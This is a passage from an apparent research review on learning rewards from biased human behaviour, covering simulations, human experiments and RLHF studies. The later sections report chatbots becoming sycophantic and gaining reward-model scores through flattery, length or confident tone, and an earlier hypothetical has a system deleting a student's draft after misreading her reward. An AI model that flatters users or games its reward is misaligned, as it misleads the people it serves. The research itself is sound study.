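Ignoring noise lowered scores far more than ignoring most biases did. The exact planner's score for unbiased people fell from 98% to 9% when they became noisy. Shah and colleagues suggest that a noiseless person usually reaches the best square in the end, even by a strange route, and a system that knows the best square can go there and stay. A learner can therefore score well even if it is wrong about most squares.

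The second method depended on the assumption that people are nearly optimal. Without the method's first two steps, the average score fell from 86% to 2.6%. The score was the same for every type of person, which suggests that the learned rewards contained no information about them. Yet this failed version best predicted what people would do on maps with new walls, so a designer who chose a method by its predictions would have chosen this one. It predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the full method and 26% for the exact planner.

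### When a biased person reveals more

Chan and colleagues avoided the need for an approximate planner by using MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, where a program can compute the effect of every possible reward exactly. Each of three states had one of four possible rewards, which gave 64 combinations. They produced eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For example, a lower discount factor makes a person myopic, and distorted transition probabilities can make them optimistic.

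When the learner was given the exact bias, it could often learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. With 30 observed steps, seven of the eight kinds of bias, each at its best setting, were more informative than rational behavior. The exception was a form of loss aversion.

In one example, a person on an icy grid can walk to a large reward or to a smaller one nearby. A rational person always goes around a hole in the ice to reach the large reward, so the learner can't tell whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. If the smaller reward is worth 1, a myopic person who looks five steps ahead goes to it, so the learner can tell its value.

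The same thing happened in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever the reward was, so the learner's uncertainty about the reward hardly fell. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front when speed mattered enough, and the learner's uncertainty fell by about half.

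These results describe the most that biased people could reveal, not what they usually reveal. Some of the most informative settings are also extreme. One family of biases raises each transition probability to the power n, then rescales the results to add up to one. With two outcomes, n = 0.69 turns a 1% chance into 4%, as the 1992 weighting function does. The most informative setting, n = 0.1, turns the same chance into 39%, and few people are likely to distort probabilities that much.

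A learner that wrongly assumed a biased person was noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored the person altogether. Chan and colleagues scored each learner by the probability it gave to the true reward. This probability is 1 in 64 before any observations, so a learner scores lower only if it becomes confident in the wrong answer.

### A rationality level for each kind of feedback

A simpler approach keeps the noisily rational model and estimates only how rational people are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, where a person halts a robot partway through its route. Earlier work usually set β, the rationality level, to 1 or another constant for all three kinds of feedback, even though answering a comparison can be much easier than steering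 a robot.

The researchers first had simulated people give feedback about four known rewards, then chose the β that best explained this feedback and used it to infer an unknown reward. When the people were noisily rational, the fitted β worked nearly as well as the true one. If these people made many mistakes, it also worked much better than the default of 1.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two options, and the difference is 2 points. If β is 1, this mistake has a probability of 12% under the true reward. If β is 5, the probability is about 0.005%, so the learner will almost rule out the true reward after one mistake. A low β can't cause this problem, because if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β.

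Ghosal and colleagues gave the simulated people biases that the learner didn't model. Fitting β helped when people were myopic or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not when they were optimistic. The fitted learner often did much worse than one that knew the bias. The best β for an optimistic person also varied a lot between rewards, so a value fitted to known rewards didn't carry over well to others. Strong myopia caused a different problem, because the noisily rational model could fit the behaviour well with nearly any reward.

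The overinsured cyclist shows why fitting β can limit the damage from a bias without correcting it. Suppose the learner is given the value of her bicycle, $1,000, and observes her buying most policies offered at $15 and $20 against a 1% risk. The noisily rational model predicts that she will buy less than half the time at any β above zero, so the best fit is β = 0. The learner then treats her choices as coin tosses, so it doesn't overvalue other things she might insure, but it also learns nothing about them from her choices.

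The rationality level, β, also affects which questions a system should ask. When β was high, demonstrations were the most informative, because a good route is chosen from all possible routes. When β was low, comparisons were more informative, because a careless demonstrator often produces a route that reveals little about the reward, while the system can choose two routes that are useful to compare. In a study with seven real people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which Ghosal and colleagues had made difficult, but made little difference to comparisons.

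### Ignoring a bias or assuming the wrong one

Shah and colleagues found that ignoring a bias often did little harm, while Chan and colleagues found that it could be worse than learning nothing. Much of the difference probably comes from how they measured success. In the first study a learner needed only to find the best square, while in the second it had to give a high probability to the exact reward, and it could fail at this even if the reward it rated most likely led to good decisions. Which result matters more depends on how the system will be used. A system that will work in the same grid needs to know only the best square, but one that will have to make new trade-offs needs to know the sizes of the rewards.

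Chan and colleagues found that assuming slightly the wrong bias was usually better than assuming none. A learner with the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited planning depth, also did better than one that assumed noisy rationality, but these biases are similar because both make a person neglect later rewards.

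An AI system that assumes people are biased can also get the direction of the bias wrong. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski simulated managers who decided how much stock to produce. About half were optimists, who systematically overestimated demand, and half were pessimists, who underestimated it. An assistant that inferred each manager's bias while giving advice earned significantly more for them than assistants that assumed everyone was optimistic, everyone was pessimistic, or nobody was biased. Managers earned 186 points with its advice and 124 without it. A system that was given the true reward and made all the decisions itself earned 188.

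As a further protection, a manager could reject this assistant's advice. In the studies of learned rewards, nobody checks the system's actions before it takes them.

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that instead attributes the student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys them. A system acting on the inferred reward could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

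### Loss aversion and probability weighting

None of these earlier simulations used the full version of prospect theory. Chan and colleagues simulated loss-averse people who misperceived rewards but weighted probabilities correctly.

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated user both distortions. The user compares two actions of a robot that moves among pedestrians, such as slowing down and turning left. Each action has 50 possible outcomes, which differ in the robot's progress, its distance from people and the number of collisions. One learner assumes the user weighs outcomes by their actual probabilities. The other uses cumulative prospect theory and estimates the distortions together with the reward.

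When the user was biased, the prospect-theory learner improved steadily with more comparisons, while the simpler learner's error stayed higher. When the user was unbiased, the simpler learner did better, because the prospect-theory learner's extra parameters for modelling bias slowed its learning. These results are preliminary and come from five runs per condition.

Tung and colleagues' study is less relevant to correcting errors because it measures success by comparing the learner's chosen action with the one the biased user would choose. If a user is too afraid of a rare collision, a learner that perfectly copies this excess caution gets a perfect score. By this measure, an insurance system for the cyclist would also score best if it overpaid exactly as she does.

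Tung and colleagues also give one simulated user a stronger bias than its label suggests. They name this user after Tversky and Kahneman and use the pair's parameters, but in a different weighting formula, which turns a 1% chance of a loss into 5.7%. The 1992 formula turns it into 4%. Their more strongly biased user treats it as 12%. Each action has only 50 simulated outcomes, so any outcome that occurs has a probability of at least 2%, and the study can't test the rarest collisions.

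The user also makes only a single choice each time. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) covers longer sequences by giving loss aversion and probability weighting to agents that learn in repeated games.

These agents learn to estimate the payoffs of strategies over several periods, then choose by the distorted value of those payoffs. The study examines how such agents play, but a test of reward inference would also need a learner that tries to recover their objectives.

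A small calculation suggests what to look for in a multi-step test. Suppose the cyclist can buy a lock that prevents theft for a number of years. The risk of theft is 1% a year, the bicycle is worth $1,000 to her, and she has no value distortion. A learner that assumes she is rational estimates the bicycle's value to her by dividing the most she would pay for the lock by the true chance of theft.

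| Years the lock lasts | Inferred value, if she distorts each year | Inferred value, if she distorts only the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,970 | $3,970 |
| 10 | $3,480 | $1,730 |
| 50 | $2,200 | $985 |

In this case, the learned reward becomes more accurate as the horizon gets longer, and the size of the improvement depends on how she combines the yearly risks. A simulation that includes only one of these two versions would not show the difference.

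In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) returned to Shah and colleagues' grids and trained a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, rather than learning how rewards lead to behaviour and then working backwards. They report near-ceiling performance, so the poor planning that held back the 2019 methods can be overcome. They also prove that, with enough data and under standard assumptions, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it observes.

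But the method needs many examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, and the people it is later applied to must behave like the people in those examples.

### What planted biases leave out

Most of the simulated people have one bias of a fixed strength, sometimes with noise added. Real people combine biases, and the effect of a combination can't always be predicted by adding up the separate effects. In Shah and colleagues' results, for example, a learner that assumed optimality scored 9% with noisy unbiased people but 87% with noisy underconfident ones. Perhaps underconfidence widens the gaps in value between moves, so noise changes fewer of people's choices.

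Shah and colleagues also assume that a person plans the same way in every task, which they call a very strong assumption because people use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Someone may be overconfident on a bicycle and timid with money, and both tendencies can change with practice.

The experimenter's knowledge of the bias can also make a method look better than it is. De Peuter and Kaski used the same model of the manager to generate decisions and to interpret them, so the possible forms of bias were built into the assistant, though it couldn't consider every possible reward. They acknowledge that they didn't test the assistant with a wrong model of the manager, and that a perfect model of a person is unlikely.

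When researchers study real behaviour, they may not be able to tell whether there is a bias. A researcher who watches a real saver avoid a good gamble doesn't know the saver's rewards or planning rule. Chen's simulation specified both, so Chen could be sure that the apparently biased savers in 495 simulated settings were perfectly rational.

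## Experiments with people

Experimenters can give people a definite goal, such as winning a game or collecting points, although they cannot program a reward into a person. When participants' choices fall short of that goal, the experimenters learn something about how people plan.

### How far ahead people look

Board games suit this approach because nearly everyone who plays wants to win. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a relative of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a model to each player's moves. The model scores a position by counting patterns of pieces, then searches ahead through the most promising moves. Like people, it ignores moves that look poor and sometimes misses a pattern. It correctly predicted 41% of the moves it had not been fitted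 to.

The researchers defined planning depth as the length of the best line of play, for both sides, that the model has worked out before it moves. Thirty people played against computer opponents for five sessions, and their depth grew by about a quarter of a step per session, or one step in all. They also gained 90 points on the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, which is enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 users of a phone app who had played at least 100 games, depth also grew by nearly one step.

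Another 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move, and they planned about 0.6 steps deeper with 20 seconds than with 5. The extra time didn't make them play any better, perhaps because they also overlooked more patterns.

The evidence that planning depth grows with practice is stronger than the evidence for the exact depth. The model estimates that most people plan four to six steps ahead, more than players say they plan and more than earlier studies found. The later steps are vague, and the model often keeps searching after its decision is settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule that stops the search sooner, the estimates fell but the effect of practice remained. Researchers also define depth in different ways. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* defines it as the number of gems a person plans to collect on a grid, in puzzles that require planning for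 one to eight gems. The board game also has no chance events and, as *Searching for answers* (2023) points out, is relatively simple.

The main difficulty for a reward learner is that no single planning depth is right for a person. If a designer measures someone's depth in the first week and keeps using that estimate, the learner may attribute better planning in the fifth week to a change in what the person wants. Measuring depth also relies on knowing that the players want to win. A parent who misses an easy win against a child may have planned badly or wanted the child to win.

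### Plans that stop at a loss

There is a pattern to when people stop looking ahead. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers a task with six states. In each state, two buttons led to two other states, and every move gained or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers planned sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. Some moves brought a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. In the 140 group, an equally good route always avoided the large loss. In the other two groups, the best route often went through the large loss to reach a gain of 140 after it.

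The volunteers tended to stop evaluating a route once it reached a large loss, which the researchers call pruning. In their model, a person stops at each step with some probability and counts the rest of the route as worth nothing. That probability was higher after a large loss than elsewhere for 40 of the 46 people. People pruned no less in the groups where it cost them money, which suggests a reflex rather than a sensible way to save effort. They could accept a large loss at the start of a short sequence, but often avoided the same loss when it came later in a long one.

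A learner can easily mistake pruning for a strong dislike of losses. Suppose one route costs 70 and then pays 140, while another pays nothing. If q is the probability that a person stops looking at the loss, the first route seems to be worth

−70 + (1 − q) · 140

When q is above one half, this is negative, and she takes the route that earns her nothing. A learner that assumes she planned to the end must infer that losing 70 feels at least as bad to her as losing 140. The learner would then pay up to 140 to spare her a loss of 70, even when nothing follows the loss and she would judge it correctly herself.

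Huys and colleagues tried to separate pruning from loss aversion by fitting models with and without each. The volunteers did weigh losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but the models still needed pruning to explain their choices. A model in which people always plan to the end predicted 77% of choices. The best model, which included pruning and an attraction to states that had brought high rewards in the past, predicted 91%. Adding loss aversion to the best model did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

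The other habit matters for the proposal to collect shorter choices. From one state, people could either gain 20 or lose 20 to reach a second state, from which they could usually get to the large gain. Taking the loss was sensible with two or more moves left but a plain mistake with only one, yet people still took it about 40% of the time on their last move. There was nothing left to prune at that point, so the shortest possible decision removed the pruning error but exposed this one. A learner that saw only those last moves could conclude that people like being in the second state.

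### A robot that expects people to avoid risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, made an early attempt to have a robot model people using prospect theory. They compared this model with the noisily rational one, first in a survey of 30 people about driving. Respondents imagined approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Most chose to stop, whether the chance that the light would turn red was 95% or 5%.

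Kwon and colleagues count stopping when the risk is 5% as a mistake, and only the prospect-theory model could predict it. But some of the questions gave no probability, and a driver who doesn't know that the risk is 5% hasn't misjudged it. A driver might also stop because running a red light can kill someone, which the $500 doesn't account for.

In another task, people and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one was quicker to build and earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people in an online study chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model can never predict that more than half of people will choose the stable tower, while the prospect-theory model matched the choices closely. This match is weak evidence, because the researchers fitted the model to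 the same choices they used to score it, and a model with several adjustable numbers can match a single percentage almost exactly.

Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters from 1992 would have led the robot to wrongly expect people to choose the unstable tower. They give the unstable tower a perceived value of about 15.7 and the stable one about 14.0, because the weighting function turns a 20% chance of a gain into 26%. The participants had learned the odds from videos, in which one unstable tower out of five stayed up. People usually underweight unlikely outcomes when they learn the odds from experience, which would explain the participants' choice. The robot did well because its designers fitted the parameters to people in the same situation instead of taking them from the 1992 study.

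Ten people then built towers with the real robot after ten practice rounds. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the prospect-theory model, it got in their way less and they finished sooner. A simple count of earlier choices might have worked as well, since the robot only had to predict which tower most people build. It already had the value of each tower, so it did not need to infer a reward.

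If the AI system had needed to infer an objective, one such choice would not have misled it much. Someone who takes 20 points over a 20% chance of 105 gives up one point on average, and a system that assumes she is rational would infer only that the unstable tower is worth at most 100 points to her. The error would grow if people also refused much better gambles, which the experiment didn't offer.

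### Changing what people believe about the ground

Prospect theory describes how people respond to odds. People can also be wrong about the odds, as with the walker who avoids a safe shortcut. Shaheen and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect the feedback people give to a system. They asked 211 people to help plan routes for Elfie, an elf who wants to reach a cookie on a grid with holes. The goal was the same for everyone, and only the beliefs about the ground varied.

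Each participant was randomly assigned maps that showed either dry grass or ice. Participants first answered questions and played a practice game, which measured their starting beliefs and habits. They then read one of two texts, chosen at random. One said the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were safe. The other said the ground was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes.

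After that they played three games in random order, with five scored maps in each:

- In the comparison game, they picked the better of two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a route to change it.
- In the intervention game, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which made Elfie plan a new route from there.

The researchers scored each answer by how closely the resulting route resembled the best routes on slippery ground and on stable ground. A high score means cautious feedback.

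On the grass maps, the reassuring text lowered the perceived risk of slipping by 1.33 standard deviations compared with the alarming text. Each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.45 standard deviations more caution in the feedback. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.593 (95% interval −0.920 to −0.292), which is the part of the text's influence that passes through the measured belief. On the ice maps, the indirect effect was −0.327 (95% interval −0.547 to −0.149). The difference between the two settings could be due to chance.

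Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on the kind of feedback. They conclude that a designer can't avoid the problem by, say, switching from comparisons to corrections, because a false belief affects both. That seems right, though a study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

The text also had a direct effect on feedback that the rating didn't account for, −0.475 on grass and −0.662 on ice. The measured belief therefore explains a little over half of the text's total effect on grass and about a third on ice. Some of the remainder may be belief that a single five-point question didn't capture. Some may come from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted, although the texts described the ground and gave no advice about routes. The estimate of the indirect effect may also be biased, because the researchers randomised the text but not the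 belief. A generally nervous person might both rate the risk as high and draw wide routes. Measuring people's habits beforehand reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 20, and 97% were from Arizona State University. The two texts differed greatly, while real misconceptions are often subtler. Participants never saw Elfie walk, so they could not find out whether she slipped. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching would always help, because someone who fears the edge may never let the agent go near it.

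Strictly speaking, the participants made no error, since the text was the best information they had about the ground. The experiment shows that people's beliefs about dynamics change their feedback, but it doesn't measure how often those beliefs are false. The researchers also didn't fit a reward to the feedback, so the size of the resulting error in a learned objective is still unknown.

### Doubts about the driver

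A person who gives feedback may also have beliefs about the system itself. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. Someone may prefer the inland road only because they doubt that the car can drive well. A learner that assumes people judge only the driving they see could infer that this person dislikes short routes, and would then keep avoiding them even after the car became an excellent driver.

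In the experiment, people compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both cars in a pair drove legally along the same road, one faster and one more carefully. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched nothing.

People who had seen the crash preferred careful driving more strongly than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person from each group at random, the probability that the one who saw the crash gave more cautious answers is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

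The result also depends on heavy filtering. Dandekar and colleagues collected data from 259 people and kept 138, after removing those who failed attention checks and balancing the groups. They then used only answers given with extremely high confidence, arguing that low confidence on online platforms usually means people are rushing. But if the crash video also changed how confident people felt, filtering by confidence could have made the groups less comparable.

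To check that the videos had changed beliefs, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety. People who had seen the crash wrote less favourable answers. Unlike Shaheen's team, the researchers didn't estimate how much of the change in preferences was due to the change in beliefs.

They tested the effect on training with simulated labellers on a grid with cliffs. The simulated agent took random actions at a fixed rate, and the labeller assumed a rate that could be right or wrong. Correct assumptions gave the best result for three of the four agents. The exception was the agent with 10% random actions, which scored 3.1 when the labeller assumed it never acted randomly and 1.5 when the labeller assumed the correct rate. In this grid, underrating a capable agent did more damage than overrating an error-prone one. An agent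 that never acted randomly scored 7.9 when the labeller assumed this and only 3.5 when the labeller expected 10% random actions. An agent that acted randomly half the time scored −7.4 when the labeller assumed the correct rate and −8.5 when the labeller assumed no random actions.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

Researchers usually respond to such findings by building a better model of human behavior. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead kept the model and changed how people were trained, what they were shown or what they were asked, so that their answers would fit it.

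Their participants learned a delivery game in which every move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. They then compared short stretches of driving that had the same starting point and the same length. The most common human model assumes that people add up the points within each stretch, which is called its partial return. A rival model assumes that they judge each stretch by its regret:

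regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

where the sum runs over the moves shown, and V and Q are the values from the Bellman equation. Because these include future rewards, regret counts what could happen after the stretch ends.

In an invented example, a van is eight moves from the goal. Route A takes three moves, collects a coin and ends nine moves from the goal. Route B takes three moves straight towards the goal and ends five moves away. Route A has the higher partial return, −2 against −3. But the best possible total is 39 points after A and 42 after B, so a person who thinks about the rest of the journey prefers B. If the learner assumes that people only add up the points shown, it must infer that the person dislikes coins, because the coin is the only difference between the routes that it takes into account.

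This mistake arises because the person looks further ahead than the learner assumes, the opposite of limited planning depth. Showing shorter clips may not shorten the horizon, because people can keep thinking ahead past the end of the clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people with no special training tended to answer according to regret.

In the largest experiment, 124 participants saw each route's partial return or regret displayed next to it. Their answers agreed more with whichever number they saw, and the rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving more often. A designer couldn't do this in practice, because computing the numbers requires the reward that the system is supposed to learn.

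Teaching people to calculate one of the two numbers also strongly changed their answers, in groups of ten. The training in partial return then carried over to a different game with a spaceship, but the training in regret did not. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation had tired them.

The easiest change to make was to the wording of the question, which was tested with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, one question was meant to make people judge a route by where it ended up, including the effect of luck. It instead moved their answers significantly towards regret,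 which ignores luck.

These results are less certain than the p-values suggest because the groups were small. The statistical tests compare individual answers, and each person in the training experiment gave 50 answers. Ten people therefore count as hundreds of observations, even though one person's answers tend to be similar.

### Measuring people or steering them

An interface that changes people's answers might also change what the system learns about what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change only how people use their reward to form preferences, not the reward itself. This is plausible in their experiments because they taught everyone the same points and could compare the learned reward with the true one. That comparison isn't possible outside the laboratory, where nobody has the true reward.

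Suppose a designer teaches the overinsured cyclist to multiply the value of her bicycle by the risk of theft and to refuse any policy that costs more than the result. She would then pay at most $10 to insure against a 1% risk, and a learner that assumes she is rational would correctly infer that she values the bicycle at $1,000. This training would help her if she had been misjudging the risk, but if she had been paying extra for peace of mind, it would remove a real preference from the data. Her answers would fit the learner's model equally well in both cases.

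Even when researchers know what people want, a closer fit between people's answers and the assumed model doesn't guarantee a better learned reward. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed the partial-return model much more closely than the control group did, but the rewards learned from their answers performed worse. The researchers attribute this to the model itself, because partial returns can fail to determine a single reward.

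Every interface influences people's answers to some degree, so leaving it unchanged does not remove the influence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system. They also cite work that treats human feedback as a survey measurement, which depends on the wording of the question. Shaheen's texts were only a few lines long but shifted feedback by about one standard deviation in total.

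Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people the system's current behaviour before asking for feedback, which they call truthful calibration if the examples are representative. Hiding the failures to get a preferred answer would be manipulation. The same reasoning could justify giving people accurate figures about breakdowns or thefts, which correct a belief and leave them free to decide how much the outcome matters. Teaching people a formula for preferences is harder to defend, because the formula partly decides that for them.

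### From bias to choice to learned reward

Most of these experiments test what shapes people's choices, but not whether a learner then misreads those choices.

| Study | Participants | Effect on choices | Effect on what a system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Opheusden and colleagues | 30 in the laboratory, 1,000 app users | Estimated planning depth, assuming players want to win | Not tested |
| Huys and colleagues | 46 | Estimated pruning, with known payoffs | Not tested |
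| Kwon and colleagues | 30, 50 and 10 | Compared models of risky choice, with known payoffs | Not tested, as the robot knew the rewards |
| Shaheen and colleagues | 211 | Changed beliefs about dynamics at random | Not tested |
| Dandekar and colleagues | 138 after filtering | Changed beliefs about the agent at random | Tested with simulated labels only |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | 124 in the largest experiment | Changed how people turn a known reward into answers | Tested with people's own answers |

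The last of these comes closest to a full test, but it changes the rule people use to compare routes and doesn't measure the harm from a mistaken belief or a misjudged risk. Hong and colleagues' landing game covered every step from a natural bias to a learned reward, but with only ten players and one unknown number.

Shaheen's team has published its data, which would allow a larger test. Researchers could train a learner on the feedback from people who had read that the ground was slippery, have it assume that everyone knew the ground was stable, and measure how far the resulting routes stray from the shortest safe ones.

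## Evidence from trained models and deployed systems

Chatbot companies learn a reward from people's choices and use it to train systems with millions of users. But they don't know what their raters really want. So when researchers find similar biases in the raters' answers and the chatbot, they may still not know whether the raters caused the chatbot's bias or whether it is an error at all.

The learner is a neural network called a reward model, which is trained on raters' comparisons to score answers. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores.

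### What raters prefer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained a lot of jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Length has a similar effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a language model told to prefer longer answers reproduced 57.1% of the human choices in one large dataset and 57.7% in another, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

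These preferences aren't necessarily mistakes. A list can be easier to read, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that longer answers are often more thorough and that users sometimes ask for detail.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while changing little else. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority view with the scores of four reward models trained on Skywork. The scores conflicted with the majority view in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while the reward models gave higher scores to answers that had them (+0.36).

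The reward models favoured some features that people disliked when they saw them in isolation, so the models did not simply inherit their preferences from people. Bharadwaj and colleagues think reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. They also suggest that people may notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers, which would explain part of the gap between the models' preferences and people's.

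Adding training examples in which the exaggerated answer was rejected reduced the average disagreement between the reward models and people to 32.5%. But for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favoured sycophantic answers less than people did, and the correction widened the gap. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes another risk, that correcting for length can lead the chatbot to get high scores through flattery or a confident tone instead.

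### How a slight preference grows

Even if a reward model captures the raters' preferences perfectly, training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how this happens when a user states a false belief and the chatbot can either agree with it or correct it.

Suppose that before training the chatbot agrees 20% of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the noisily rational formula with β = 1, the agreeing answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised form of training that Shapira and colleagues study,

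new odds of agreeing = old odds · exp(b · 0.41)

where b sets how strongly training favours high rewards over staying close to the original chatbot. (This assumes that all agreeing answers have the same reward, and all corrections too.)

| Strength of training, b | How often the chatbot agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Another common method is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. With ten answers, this chatbot agrees unless all ten are corrections, so it agrees 89% of the time. That rate would be the same even if raters preferred agreement in only 51% of comparisons, because the method uses only the order of the scores.

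A majority preference for agreement doesn't always have this effect. Suppose there is one correction and ten possible agreeing answers. Raters prefer nine of the ten to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, dangerous answer only 1% of the time. On average, raters then prefer an agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons, but the dangerous answer's reward is so low that the average reward for agreeing answers is slightly below the correction's. Very light training makes this chatbot agree a little less often. Stronger training makes it agree more, because it learns to avoid the dangerous answer and use the other nine.

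Shapira and colleagues tested the link from reward to behaviour with factual questions that included a user's mistaken guess. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made the system agree more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

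So the learned reward favoured the truth in most cases but went against it in a large minority. The experiment doesn't show that biased raters were responsible, because the researchers used existing reward models without changing them. They describe earlier evidence on this point as mostly observational.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer agreement. The rater may find it kinder, which could be a considered preference, or may share the user's misconception, which is a factual error. They conjecture that if the second reason is important, the bias should be stronger when users rate the answers to their own questions, but they have not tested this.

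### Giving suspicious answers less weight

Ghosal and colleagues estimated a separate β for each kind of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, estimate one for each comparison. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

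where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls.

Their example is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who makes this mistake should get a high D and a β near 0, while one who answers correctly should get a β near 1.

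A β that varies between choices can achieve this, but a fixed β can't, just as it couldn't correct the estimate of what the cyclist's bicycle was worth to her. Suppose three of four raters choose the wrong answer, and β is 0.05 for each of their choices and 0.95 for the fourth rater's correct choice. The wrong answer then has a total weight of 0.15 and the correct answer has 0.95, so the learned reward favours the correct answer.

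Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to elicit biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. They created labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four, rather than collecting them from real raters, and tuned a small language model on them.

| Training labels, biased to correct | Correct answers with fixed β | Correct answers with adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
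| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before tuning, the model answered 42.4% of these questions correctly. On a smaller set of questions, the method scored 49.2%, while fixed values of β scored about 9 to 10%. The method also beat the untuned model by 8.3 points on the smaller set, but with only 21 test questions that difference could be due to chance. Its score on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

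The fixed-β results show how completely a learner can absorb a systematic error. The improvement from adjusting β depended on how often the judge recognised the bias. Compared with a fixed β, adjusting it raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

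The judge therefore provides the assumption about what counts as an error. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this assumption can't come from choices alone. For each type of bias, the researchers also used 20 examples with known answers to check whether the judge had the direction backwards, and reversed its verdicts where it did. Their main comparisons are with fixed and random values of β, so it is hard to tell how much the raters' labels add to the judge's verdicts. A comparison with a model trained on those verdicts alone would help show this.

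Unlike the Linda problem, a choice like the cyclist's may have no right answer, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They defend the method by arguing that it reinterprets choices only in situations where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally.

### Biases that raters did not teach

A chatbot can also learn a human-like bias from pretraining instead of from raters. Before developers tune a language model, they pretrain it to predict a very large amount of text, much of it written by people with the same biases.

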